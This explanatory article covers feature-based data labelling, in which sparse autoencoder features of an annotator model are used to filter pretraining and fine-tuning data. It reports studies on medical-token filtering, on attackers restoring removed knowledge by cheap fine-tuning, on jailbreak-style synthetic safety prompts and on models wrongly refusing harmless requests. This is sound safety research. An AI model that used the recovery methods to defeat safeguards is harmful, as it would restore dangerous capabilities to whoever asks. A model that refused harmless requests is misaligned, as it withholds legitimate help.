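# Using a model's internal features to label the training data of its successors

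## What does it mean to label training data with a model's internal features?

Feature-based data labelling is a way to choose what a language model learns from. Developers run an existing model over text, record which parts of its internal activity respond to each passage, and use that record to label passages as, say, medical, abusive or dangerous. They remove, add or reweight the labelled passages before training another model. The model whose activity supplies the labels is the annotator model, and the model trained on the labelled data is its successor. The two don't have to belong to the same family.

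### Why developers filter training data, and with what

A model trained on a large part of the public web learns much of what is there, including capabilities its developers don't want it to have. Teaching it afterwards to refuse requests leaves the knowledge in place. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Users can recover the capability with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals) or a little further training.

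Filtering targets the source material instead. In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog, the AI company Anthropic describes the basic version, in which researchers used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold, and pretrained a model from scratch on the rest. Moving the threshold traded safety against usefulness. Some of this tradeoff may be unavoidable, since general scientific knowledge is useful to both honest and malicious users.

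The usual tools for this work use the text itself. Blocklists and similar rules take the least computation. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining relies on simple ones, which exclude particular web addresses or explicit profanity and remove only a small amount of harmful content. A broader blocklist can catch much more, but it can also flag ordinary technical text. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers wrote a blocklist by hand to find text about AI systems turning against people, aiming to catch all 230 examples they had labelled while filtering out under a tenth of the data. The terms that triggered it most often were everyday technical ones, such as "machine learning" and "neural networks".

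Text classifiers are small models that learn from labelled examples to score new text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits one that came with the recipe for Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. Language-model judges are larger models that grade each document according to a written prompt, which takes far more computation. Developers therefore combine the two. In *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, a toxicity classifier accepts the clearly clean samples and rejects the clearly toxic ones, and only the ambiguous ones go to a judge.

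Commercial developers work in much the same way. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists keyword rules, hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files) and model-based classifiers among its possible measures against illegal content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more detail about the first model from Reflection, a company that builds open-weight models. Reflection's team filtered sexual and similar content out of the pretraining data and removed sensitive personal information, but left detectors for individual harms to future work. The report describes quality filtering in the most detail. A strong language model rated several hundred thousand documents, and the team trained a small classifier on those ratings. They then used the classifier to sort the English web text into twenty tiers, kept the top nine,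 and repeated the best documents about twice in training. The classifier thus extended the strong model's labels to the rest of the text, and the labels determined how often each document was used in training. Feature-based labelling follows the same process, except that the first labels come from a model's internal features.

### From activations to features

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, that vector has 4,096 entries. The activation depends on the context as well as the token, so "virus" has a different activation in an article about influenza than in one about computer security.

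The separate entries are hard to interpret. Many respond to several unrelated concepts, probably because, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, models represent more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small additional network that tries to undo this mixing. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

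$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ the rebuilt copy, $\mathbf{b}$ a fixed offset, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ the direction for entry $i$ of a dictionary with $F$ entries. The number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of entry $i$ on this token. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes these strengths by multiplying the activation by learned weights, adding a learned constant and setting every negative result to zero. The second half, the decoder, computes the sum.

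An SAE must also keep most of the strengths at zero, or it could copy the activation without separating anything. One method adds a penalty to the training objective that grows with the strengths, and another sets a hard limit on how many can be nonzero. The SAEs in the Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public set built for Alibaba's Qwen models, keep only the 50 or 100 largest strengths on each token. A smaller SAE in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) allows at most 8 of its 6,144 entries to be active at once.

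Each dictionary entry is a feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, but weaker ones also occurred on references to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. Labelling schemes often require a minimum activation strength for this reason. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so the features may miss a good deal of information.

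An SAE produces numbered features without names. It is trained without a list of concepts to find, so, as *SAGE* (2025) points out, researchers have to infer what a feature means after training. They usually collect the texts that activate the feature most strongly and have a language model write a short summary of what the texts share, called a feature description. An SAE can have millions of features, too many to interpret by hand, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues automated both the writing of descriptions and the scoring of their quality in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). Descriptions vary greatly in breadth. In one SAE for Google's Gemma 2, Rathi and Radford found a feature for "references to health and medical information" and another for research data on a single drug, Galafold. Other features have no clear pattern.

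Developers who already have labelled examples can skip the dictionary and train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. The kind of linear probe tested in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) learns one direction in activation space and scores a text by how far its activations point that way. A probe is trained to detect the one property its labels mark, whereas a dictionary's features exist before the developer decides what to look for, and the developer has to find the right one.

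Finding the right feature may still take labels. A developer can search the feature descriptions without any, or can compare how often each feature fires on examples labelled harmful and harmless, as the Qwen team did for toxicity. The same study of probes also includes a hybrid that selects the features that best separate two labelled classes and then learns a weight for each.

### One sentence through the pipeline

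Suppose a web forum contains the sentence "Mix the two cleaners in his bathroom and the fumes will teach him a lesson." The sentence has no profanity and no word that a sensible blocklist would ban. A developer who wants to keep a successor from learning how to injure people has picked three features by their descriptions: "hazardous mixtures of household chemicals", "intent to hurt a particular person" and "safety warnings".

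The developer runs the annotator model over the sentence and saves each token's activation at one layer. The SAE's encoder turns each activation into a short list of active features. The developer ignores most of these, which concern grammar, bathrooms or the tone of forum posts. The chemical feature reaches a strength of 7 on "fumes" and the intent feature reaches 5 on "lesson", both above a threshold of 4, while the warning feature stays at zero.

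A feature combined with a threshold and a label makes a labelling function, which is a rule that either labels an example, possibly wrongly, or abstains. The term comes from *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016), which used it for hand-written rules. Those functions return 1 or −1 for the two possible labels and 0 for an abstention, and they may overlap and contradict one another. In the example, the chemical and intent features give the label "harmful". The warning feature would give the label "harmless" if it fired, but it doesn't fire here, so it abstains.

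A rule then combines the votes into one label. Consider a second sentence: "Never mix the two cleaners in a small bathroom, because the fumes can kill." The chemical feature fires again, the warning feature votes "harmless" and the intent feature abstains. Under the Qwen team's rule for toxicity, one selected feature firing on one token is enough to remove a text, so this safety advice would be removed along with the threat. Requiring two harmful votes would remove the threat and keep the advice. A third option is a label model, a statistical model that estimates each labelling function's accuracy from the pattern of agreements and disagreements, and weights the votes accordingly.

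A developer can use the labels to drop whole documents or to act only on the flagged tokens. Rathi and Radford, who tested token filtering on medical text, compare two ways of acting on tokens. In loss masking, the flagged tokens stay in the successor's input as context for later tokens, but the successor isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder in the input, which breaks the surrounding context. Reweighting is milder and changes only how often an example appears. Labels can also show what a dataset lacks. The Qwen team looked for safety-related features that no example in an existing training set activated, then generated new examples to activate them.

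Finally, the developer trains the successor on the altered data. The annotator's features can influence the successor only through the text that someone cut, kept or wrote because of them.

Labelling data at full scale usually takes an extra step. Running a nine-billion-parameter model and its SAE over an entire pretraining corpus would have taken too much compute for Rathi and Radford, so they labelled a sample with features, trained a much smaller classifier on those labels and used it to filter the corpus. The classifier makes its own errors in addition to any it learned from the feature labels.

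### Measuring the labels

Suppose the forum data contain a million documents, of which 1,000 are harmful, meaning that they help people injure others. The prevalence of harmful documents is 0.1%. If the rule flags 3,000 documents and 800 of those are harmful, its precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) is 27%, and its recall (the share of harmful documents that it flags) is 80%.

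Precision is low here even though the rule wrongly flags only about one harmless document in 450. Harmless documents are so numerous that even this small error rate produces more false flags than correct ones. If 10,000 of the million documents were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, precision would rise to 79%. Precision measured on a test set that is half harmful and half harmless is therefore a poor guide to precision on a web corpus.

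This problem occurs in real filters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) audited a text-based safety classifier by examining 975 documents that the classifier had placed in its severe category. The audit confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. Typical false alarms included source code, domain-registration records and safety data sheets, which are similar to the warning about cleaners.

An audit of this kind measures only precision, because recall also depends on the harmful documents that the filter let through. When harmful documents are rare, a random sample of what the filter let through will contain hardly any, which makes recall harder to measure. Reflection's team had the same problem with a filter for badly transcribed pages in Beam's training data. They oversampled the pages most likely to be faulty, which required knowing roughly where the faults were, and then corrected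 the totals for the oversampling. They estimated 89.5% precision and 92.0% recall across the corpus.

### What a text contains and what it teaches

All of these labels describe a text's content, but a developer who filters for safety cares about its effect, meaning what the successor would be able or inclined to do after training on it. The warning about cleaners is harmless in intent, but a model could learn from it that the mixture is deadly. A general chemistry chapter might add more to a dangerous skill than a forum threat does, without activating any feature on the developer's list.

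Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier can miss useful data. It identifies tokens that carry knowledge of a domain, as a stand-in for tokens that improve a model's capability in it, but some data build a capability without containing the knowledge. Rathi and Radford also recall that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, surprisingly picked up some basic French from a few phrases left in its English training documents. Labeling those documents by their main content would have correctly marked them as English but missed the French.

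Attribution methods directly estimate how much a training example changes a model's later behaviour. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering data on such estimates in future work. A feature provides more indirect evidence of this effect, since it reflects how the annotator model represents a passage. Only training experiments can show whether that representation predicts how the passage affects a successor.

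### What features might add

Text filters are well established, so using features is only worth the trouble if it has some advantage. One claimed advantage is that it requires fewer human labels. On a multilingual toxicity task, the Qwen team cut the labelled examples used for choosing features to a tenth and kept about 99% of the classification performance. The method doesn't save computation, since someone must first train the SAE and then run the annotator model over every text to be labelled.

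Another advantage is that features activate on single tokens, so a developer can cut one dangerous passage from a long and otherwise useful document. Text classifiers can also work at this level, but they need labels for individual tokens or some substitute, and token labels are much scarcer than document labels.

The third is that a person can inspect the reasons for a label. With the Qwen team's rule, every flag can be traced to a particular feature, layer and token, whereas a trained classifier may return only a score. How much the trace explains depends on the feature's description, which may be wrong because a language model writes it, usually from the texts that activate the feature most.

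## Does filtering pretraining data with feature labels change the next model?

Filtering pretraining data with feature labels does change the next model, at least for small models and medical knowledge. The main evidence comes from Rathi and Radford, who used SAE features to label medical tokens, then pretrained a series of models from scratch on the remaining tokens. The resulting models were far worse at medicine and almost as good at other subjects. One of their side experiments suggests that this effect may depend fairly little on the features.

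Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show them. They chose it because small models can learn it and because it is closely related to biology, which the filter should leave alone. Their definition of medicine follows the topics of the medical exams they later used as tests. It covers symptoms, treatments, drugs, devices, human physiology and disease, and leaves out psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and health policy.

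### Labelling the tokens

Rathi and Radford used Gemma 2 9B as the annotator model, with a ready-made SAE of about 16,000 features trained on its layer 31 activations. They found that later layers had better features for this task, probably because the model separates medicine from biology more clearly there.

To find the medical features, they had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, describe every feature, and the larger Claude Sonnet 4 sort the descriptions into medical and non-medical. Rathi and Radford scored the descriptions with a method from Paulo and colleagues, which checks roughly how well a description picks out the texts that activate its feature, and discarded every feature whose description scored below 0.9. About 600 medical features remained, or less than 4% of the dictionary.

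A token received the label "medical" if at least two of these features fired on it at four or more standard deviations above their mean activation. One feature wasn't enough, partly because feature descriptions vary in quality and partly because of feature splitting, in which one concept is divided among several features. For example, a broad health feature can fire on a word from ordinary biochemistry, and requiring a second feature to fire makes that mistake less likely.

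This rule alone would mostly catch technical terms. In the phrase "insert the catheter", only "catheter" might pass, although the whole phrase is medical advice. Rathi and Radford therefore also labelled a token as medical if it was next to a labelled token and at least one medical feature was active on it at any strength. They repeated this until no more labels changed. The label could then spread from "catheter" to "the", and from there to "insert". They chose the thresholds mostly by looking at the results, and they describe the labels as systematically noisy.

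### From feature labels to a cheap classifier

Rathi and Radford used these labels only to train a smaller classifier, partly to save compute and partly because earlier work had found that simple probes classify text better than SAE features do.

The classifier is a linear probe trained on 8.2 million tokens, half medical and half not, drawn from 128,000 labelled documents. About three quarters of the documents were academic papers and the rest were educational web pages. An ordinary language model processes only the text before a word, but the word's meaning often depends on what follows, so the probe takes its input from two small language models, one that reads left to right and one that reads right to left.

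Rathi and Radford measured the classifier with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The final version, built on two 224-million-parameter models, scored 0.856 on held-out text from the same mixture and 0.894 on educational web pages, the kind of text it would later filter. A pair of 61-million-parameter models had already scored 0.880 on the web pages. ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters, scored 0.812, so a small model pretrained on suitable text scored higher and took less compute.

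These F1 scores measure agreement with the feature labels. If the features missed a medical topic, a classifier that caught it would score lower than one that missed it too. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this and say they want a classifier that generalises past the noise in its labels, so it should not match them perfectly. Without tokens labelled by people, though, the F1 score can't show how far the classifier does this.

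Some indirect evidence suggests that classifiers with higher scores make better filters. Rathi and Radford filtered the corpus with each of their classifiers, setting each one to flag exactly 20% of tokens. The classifiers with higher scores generally produced models that lost more medical ability for the same loss elsewhere.

### Masking and removing tokens

A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. Its training loss adds up the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token, so a lower loss means better predictions. Loss masking leaves the flagged tokens out of that sum:

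$$L = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $m_t$ is 0 if the classifier flagged that token and 1 otherwise. The model still sees flagged tokens as context when it predicts later ones. Suppose a document contains "She takes warfarin, so she avoids kale", and the classifier flags only "warfarin". The model never learns to predict the drug's name, but it does learn that the name makes "kale" more likely, and so learns a little about what the drug does.

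Removal prevents this by hiding the flagged tokens in the input as well. The model then cannot learn anything from the word "warfarin", but it has to train on a sentence with a missing word.

Either method lets a developer keep the rest of the document, which matters because medical text is widely scattered. Only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens, according to the classifier. A separate document-level classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but the feature labels marked only half of the tokens in those documents as medical. Dropping whole documents would therefore discard much non-medical text and still leave medical passages in the remaining documents.

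### What the filtered models lost

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They trained larger models on more data, in the proportion that makes best use of a given amount of compute. They compared no filtering, document filtering, loss masking and token removal.

Their main measure is the compute slowdown, which compares the compute used to train a filtered model with the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. At the largest model size, the unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 as much compute as a model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 as much as one trained with document filtering. Both gaps widened as the models grew, because filtered models improved more slowly at medicine as compute increased.

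The 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending the trend line beyond the data. Compute in such a series grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model used on the order of a thousand times as much as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model smaller than any in the series. The widening gap is better supported than the exact size of the slowdown.

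The test texts could also make the filter look better than it is. Rathi and Radford used PubMed articles for medicine, bioRxiv articles for biology, and papers from arXiv and PhilPapers for everything else. Claude Sonnet 4 removed off-topic documents, and the feature-labelling method then removed off-topic tokens. Any medical wording that the features miss would therefore both escape the filter and be missing from the medical test.

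Question-answering tests avoid this problem because people outside the project wrote the questions. After further training to answer multiple-choice questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one Indian and one American. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering on the American set and on the medical part of MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. It also slightly lowered scores in biology but had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities.

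Rathi and Radford also asked chat versions of the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Their figures for token filtering differ within the paper. Answers are ten times less correct and four times less relevant and coherent than the baseline's in the main text, but up to twenty times and three times in the chart caption. Asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the one trained with removal described botulism as a kind of cell division. The document-filtered model wrote about food poisoning but named the wrong bacteria. All the models did about equally well on general instructions with no medical content.

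Filtering also had to start early. When Rathi and Radford masked medical tokens only after the first 40% of a training run, filtering was about ten times less effective. They suggest that a developer could therefore add the removed material back late in training and offer the resulting model only to trusted users, without starting over.

The same trend with size appears in protein models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, with sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering harmed predictions about viral proteins more at each larger size and barely changed predictions about other proteins. The labels came from a biological database, so the trend doesn't depend on labelling data with features or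 a text classifier.

### A partial replication

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) has come closest to repeating the experiment. It mainly studies a different method, in which a model periodically trains to get worse at predicting medical documents while it learns from filtered text. For comparison, Glarou and Jaggi rebuilt the token filter. They again took medical features from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, trained a probe on the resulting labels, and removed the flagged tokens, but they required three active features per token instead of two.

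The table compares the rebuilt token filter with a document filter that removed the top-scoring documents, which held 20% of all tokens. The token filter hid 15% of tokens, or 20% for the largest model. Each loss figure shows how much higher a filtered model's loss was than an unfiltered model's when predicting the correct answers to test questions. The last two columns give the number of PubMed tokens a filtered model needed in later training to match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text.

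| Model size | Medical loss, document filter | Medical loss, token filter | Biology loss, document filter | Biology loss, token filter | Recovery tokens, document filter | Recovery tokens, token filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | +1.39 | +2.39 | +0.49 | +0.80 | 0.13M | 0.16M |
| 224M | +1.24 | +2.47 | +0.30 | +0.61 | 0.12M | 0.18M |
| 521M | +1.37 | +2.61 | +0.40 | +0.72 | 0.12M | 0.18M |
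| 1,030M | +1.27 | +3.04 | +0.44 | +1.01 | 0.10M | 0.23M |

The token filter did roughly twice as much damage to medical answers as the other filter at every size, which supports the original finding. It also did roughly twice as much damage to biology. Both filters damaged medical answers about three or four times as much as biology, so these runs don't show that filtering tokens is more selective.

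Rathi and Radford had found that token filtering was more selective than document filtering. They trained 521-million-parameter models with filters that removed 3% to 50% of tokens, and at any given level of medical loss, the token filter harmed biology performance less than the document filter did. Their test of selectivity is fairer because it compares the two filters at equal strength, while Glarou and Jaggi set their token filter to match a different method. However, Rathi and Radford measured loss on the articles that their own feature labels had cleaned. Glarou and Jaggi warn of a similar problem in their web-text results, where one classifier chose both the training and test documents, so the two sets may share the classifier's errors. The figures in the table come from outside benchmarks.

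### How easily an attacker can restore the knowledge

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and train it further, so its developer has to assume that somebody will try to restore the knowledge that filtering removed. Rathi and Radford simulated this by fine-tuning their models on PubMed text until the medical loss matched that of the unfiltered model.

The baseline was RMU, an unlearning method that alters a finished model so that medical text produces scrambled activations. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as much text to undo as RMU, loss masking took 3 times as much, and token removal took 13 times as much. RMU had looked stronger before the attack because its medical loss was much higher, but that loss fell steeply within a few steps, while the filtered models learned the subject more gradually.

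Rathi and Radford's figures imply that token removal took nearly nine times as much text to undo as document filtering. When Glarou and Jaggi rebuilt the experiment, token removal took 1.26 times as much for the smallest model and 2.16 times for the largest. They also found the opposite order for the other two methods, with RMU lasting about 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as document filtering. The two studies used different optimisers and model sizes, and Glarou and Jaggi tuned RMU separately at each size, any of which might explain the gap. Both studies found an advantage for token removal over document filtering, but its size remains uncertain.

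The amounts of text are small in any case. The largest token-filtered model in the rebuilt version matched the unfiltered model's PubMed loss after 0.23 million tokens, about as much text as two novels. But matching the loss on PubMed articles isn't the same as relearning medicine. When the 521-million-parameter model reached that point, its loss on medical test questions was still 2.34 above the unfiltered model's, down only slightly from 2.64. The model may have adapted to PubMed's style and vocabulary well before it learned many facts. If so, this kind of test makes filtering look easier to undo than it is.

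Recovery can be cheap even when the measure is stricter. For *Deep Ignorance*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI filtered documents about biological threats out of the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Restoring the missing knowledge took up to 305 million tokens of training, which Maiwald and colleagues estimate would cost an attacker about $50 in computing time. Their own largest protein model recovered for less than $80. Both sums assume that the attacker already has suitable training text, which may be harder to get than the computing time.

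The studies found opposite trends in how the amount of training needed to recover changes with model size. In Rathi and Radford's series, larger models needed a smaller share of their original training compute, whereas in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, larger models needed a larger share of training tokens. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

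### Can a model refuse questions about a subject it never learned?

A developer might worry that a model without medical knowledge can't recognise a medical question, and so can't learn to decline it. Earlier work on toxic text gave some support to this worry, since models that had seen less of it were worse at identifying it.

Rathi and Radford tested this by training their chat models to refuse health questions and answer general ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model trained with loss masking did slightly worse than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused general questions nearly as often as health questions.

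Rathi and Radford suggest that the task was easier than it appears. After token removal, the model has had little training on medical words, so it can learn to refuse whenever the wording is unfamiliar. Toxic text gives no such clue because it mostly uses ordinary words. A further test gave some support for this explanation. Filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text nearly as well as unfiltered ones, but models trained with token filtering were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

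That weakness could matter for dangerous subjects, where a developer wants a model to refuse some questions and answer very similar ones. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, studied this harder case with hazardous biology questions and ordinary virology questions. They left the hazardous text in the training data and put a marker before each dangerous sentence. They then trained the model to answer dangerous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way refused 33 of the 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 97 for a model trained only to refuse.

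Lee and colleagues also varied how many of the hazardous answers in the training data were correct. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This is more consistent with Rathi and Radford's results than it first seems. A model may be able to refuse a whole subject without knowing much about it, but it seems to need some knowledge to choose which questions within that subject to refuse. The marking method only works if users can't access the model's parameters, because the model still contains the dangerous knowledge.

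### How good do the labels have to be?

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of bad labels by flipping some of the classifier's decisions at random and training models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data. When the labels were mostly right, a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but once they were poor, more errors made less difference. Random errors are probably the mildest kind, since they scatter across the corpus. Flipping labels at random doesn't imitate the effect of a missing feature, which could leave a whole topic unfiltered.

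A developer with a weak classifier can compensate by flagging more text. Rathi and Radford lowered the classifier's threshold so that it caught nearly all medical tokens along with many harmless ones. With enough compute, models trained this way came closer to the goal of combining weak medical knowledge with good general ability, because a large model can learn other subjects from the remaining text. However, this approach loses some performance in every subject.

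Glarou and Jaggi made the same trade in their document filter. The threshold with the best F1 score would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus. They lowered the threshold until the filter removed 99% of medical documents, although more than half of the documents it removed weren't medical.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a probe can become more accurate than the labels it is trained on. They trained probes on a 13-million-parameter model, used them to label new text, and trained a probe on a 224-million-parameter model with those labels. The larger model's probe was more accurate than its training labels at the token level but consistently less accurate at the document level. They don't establish why, but the token-level result is encouraging for anyone who starts with rough token labels, including labels from features.

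The test with coarse labels is the most direct evidence on whether features are necessary. Rathi and Radford used Claude Sonnet 4 instead of an SAE to label whole documents or single sentences as medical, then gave each token the label of its document or sentence. Token classifiers trained on these labels agreed with the feature labels almost as well as classifiers trained on the feature labels themselves. They were slightly worse as filters, and the gap widened as the models trained on the filtered data got larger.

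In the comparison between 7,000-fold and 30-fold, the document filter was trained on Claude's labels and the token filter on feature labels, so the filters differed in their source of labels as well as in the size of the text they removed. A token classifier trained on Claude's labels did nearly as well as the one trained on feature labels, so most of the advantage probably comes from filtering individual tokens. The feature labels seem to add a smaller improvement, which might matter more at larger scales.

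### From medicine to dangerous knowledge

Medicine suits this method well because it has its own vocabulary, makes up a good part of educational text, and had hundreds of features in one SAE. Rathi and Radford note that SAEs trained on small models might not have enough suitable features for harder subjects. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

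The direct evidence on weapons comes from filters that don't use features. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the Anthropic document filter mentioned earlier, which targeted material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, and the model kept its useful abilities. This effect is much smaller than the drop to chance in medicine.

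The trained models also differed from the ones a developer would want to protect. They were successors to Gemma 2 9B only in that they came later. They were all much smaller than Gemma and had a different design and tokeniser. Both Gemma and the Claude models that sorted its features were far more capable than the models they helped train. Rathi and Radford point out that a frontier developer won't have this advantage, because the next model is supposed to be better than any existing annotator. Nobody has yet shown how accurate the labels would be when the annotator and the model being trained are about equally capable.

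A very capable model might also need less text to learn from. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that filtering could stop becoming more effective as models grow, and then become less effective, if large models can learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that slip through. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also notes that filtering limits what a model knows but doesn't stop it from using dangerous material supplied later through a search tool or a document. Rathi and Radford therefore recommend other safeguards alongside filtering.

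Some researchers have begun to filter tokens by their effect on the model instead of by their subject. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution methods, fine-tuned one of EleutherAI's filtered models on 130 million tokens of mostly biosecurity text and estimated how much each token contributed to the model's performance on biosecurity questions. Filtering out tokens according to those estimates raised the loss on the questions by 0.062, while filtering out tokens at random raised it by 0.003. A filter based on feature labels would presumably also beat random filtering, so it is still unclear which of the two methods would remove more of the skill.

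## How have features been used to choose fine-tuning data?

Researchers have used features to flag fine-tuning examples, rank them, reverse their labels and write new ones. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a much smaller dataset, teaching it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and answer in a certain style. These datasets are small enough for developers to run the annotator model over every example, which Rathi and Radford couldn't do with a pretraining corpus.

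In the main projects, researchers run a model on two sets of text that differ in some property, such as toxic and clean comments or preferred and rejected answers, and find the features that respond most differently to the two. They then score each training example by how strongly it activates those features. Some projects use a single direction in activation space, as a probe does, instead of SAE features. The annotator is usually the model they will fine-tune or a closely related one, so unlike the medical experiments, these projects don't depend on an annotator far more capable than its successor.

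All the projects except one, a toxicity classifier, retrained a model to test the scores. Most concern safety, but SAERL and similar methods use SAE features to select data that improve a model's capabilities.

### Flagging toxic text

In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen team built a toxicity classifier out of features alone. They took about 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages, half of them toxic, and used 4,000 to choose the features and 1,000 to test them. A feature counts as firing on a text if it is active on at least one token. The team scored each feature $f$ by how much more often it fires on toxic texts:

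$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{clean})$$

A feature that fired on 80% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones would score 0.75. The team kept between one and ten of the highest-scoring features at a given layer and flagged any text on which at least one fired. They didn't read the feature descriptions or learn any weights.

On English, the best layer gave an F1 score above 0.90 in both models tested, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Using more than a few features added little. Choosing the best layer on the test texts slightly inflates these scores, but picking the layer with the highest $\Delta_f$ on the selection texts gave scores nearly as high.

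The even split between toxic and clean texts matters more, because precision falls when toxic texts are rare. A rule with 90% precision and recall on this test would have only about 8% precision in a dataset where 1% of texts were toxic.

Features chosen on English also worked fairly well on Russian and French. They did much worse on Arabic and Chinese, and worst on Amharic. When the team chose features separately for each language, the chosen features overlapped most between European languages and in the middle layers. This suggests that the model represents some kinds of toxicity in a form shared by several languages, and others in language-specific forms. Combining the best feature from each of several layers helped most in the harder languages.

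The F1 scores measure how well the filter agrees with the dataset's toxicity labels. The Qwen team didn't train a model on data with the flagged texts removed, so they didn't test how the filter would affect a successor.

### Writing examples for missing features

The Qwen team did retrain a model for their second use of features, finding gaps in safety data. This data pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. Developers usually collect the data by topic and can easily miss unusual kinds of request.

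The team began with the features of an SAE for layer 30 of Qwen3-8B. A language model read each feature's description and rated how relevant it was to safety training, and those rated above a threshold became targets. The team then ran a safety dataset, WildJailbreak, through Qwen3-8B to find the targets that no example activated.

For each target feature, a language model turned the feature's description into a plain request, then rewrote that request in the style of a jailbreak. It also wrote a refusal if the request was harmful and a normal answer otherwise. The team then ran each prompt through Qwen3-8B and kept it only if the target feature fired.

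The resulting examples activated 99.74% of the target features. The same number of synthetic safety examples written without targets left many features inactive, as did natural examples from WildJailbreak. However, the method almost guarantees high coverage, because the team discarded every example that missed its target. A feature also counts as covered once a single example activates it, so coverage doesn't show whether a model has enough examples to learn from.

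Measuring what the model learned is a fairer test. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general instructions plus various safety examples, then measured the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded and the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Safety examples added | Successful attacks | Wrong refusals | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
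| 8,000 natural | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 4,000 natural, 4,000 untargeted synthetic | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 natural, 4,000 feature-targeted synthetic | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |
| 120,000 natural | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |

The feature-targeted mixture raised safety accuracy by six points over natural data at the same budget, and nearly matched the result from 120,000 natural examples. But safety accuracy weights harmful and harmless requests equally, and all of the gain came from the harmless ones. Wrong refusals fell by 14 points, while successful attacks rose by two.

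Every rate in the table is a multiple of half a percentage point, which would fit a test of about 200 requests of each kind. At that size, a two-point difference could easily be chance, but a 14-point difference probably isn't. The method therefore seems to have made the model better at recognising harmless requests but no harder to attack.

That result is useful, but the Qwen team had designed the method to extend refusals to rare dangerous situations. Many descriptions of safety features may have led to harmless requests that looked dangerous, and the helpful answers to these may have taught the model when not to refuse. Training separately on the harmful and harmless halves of the synthetic data would test this.

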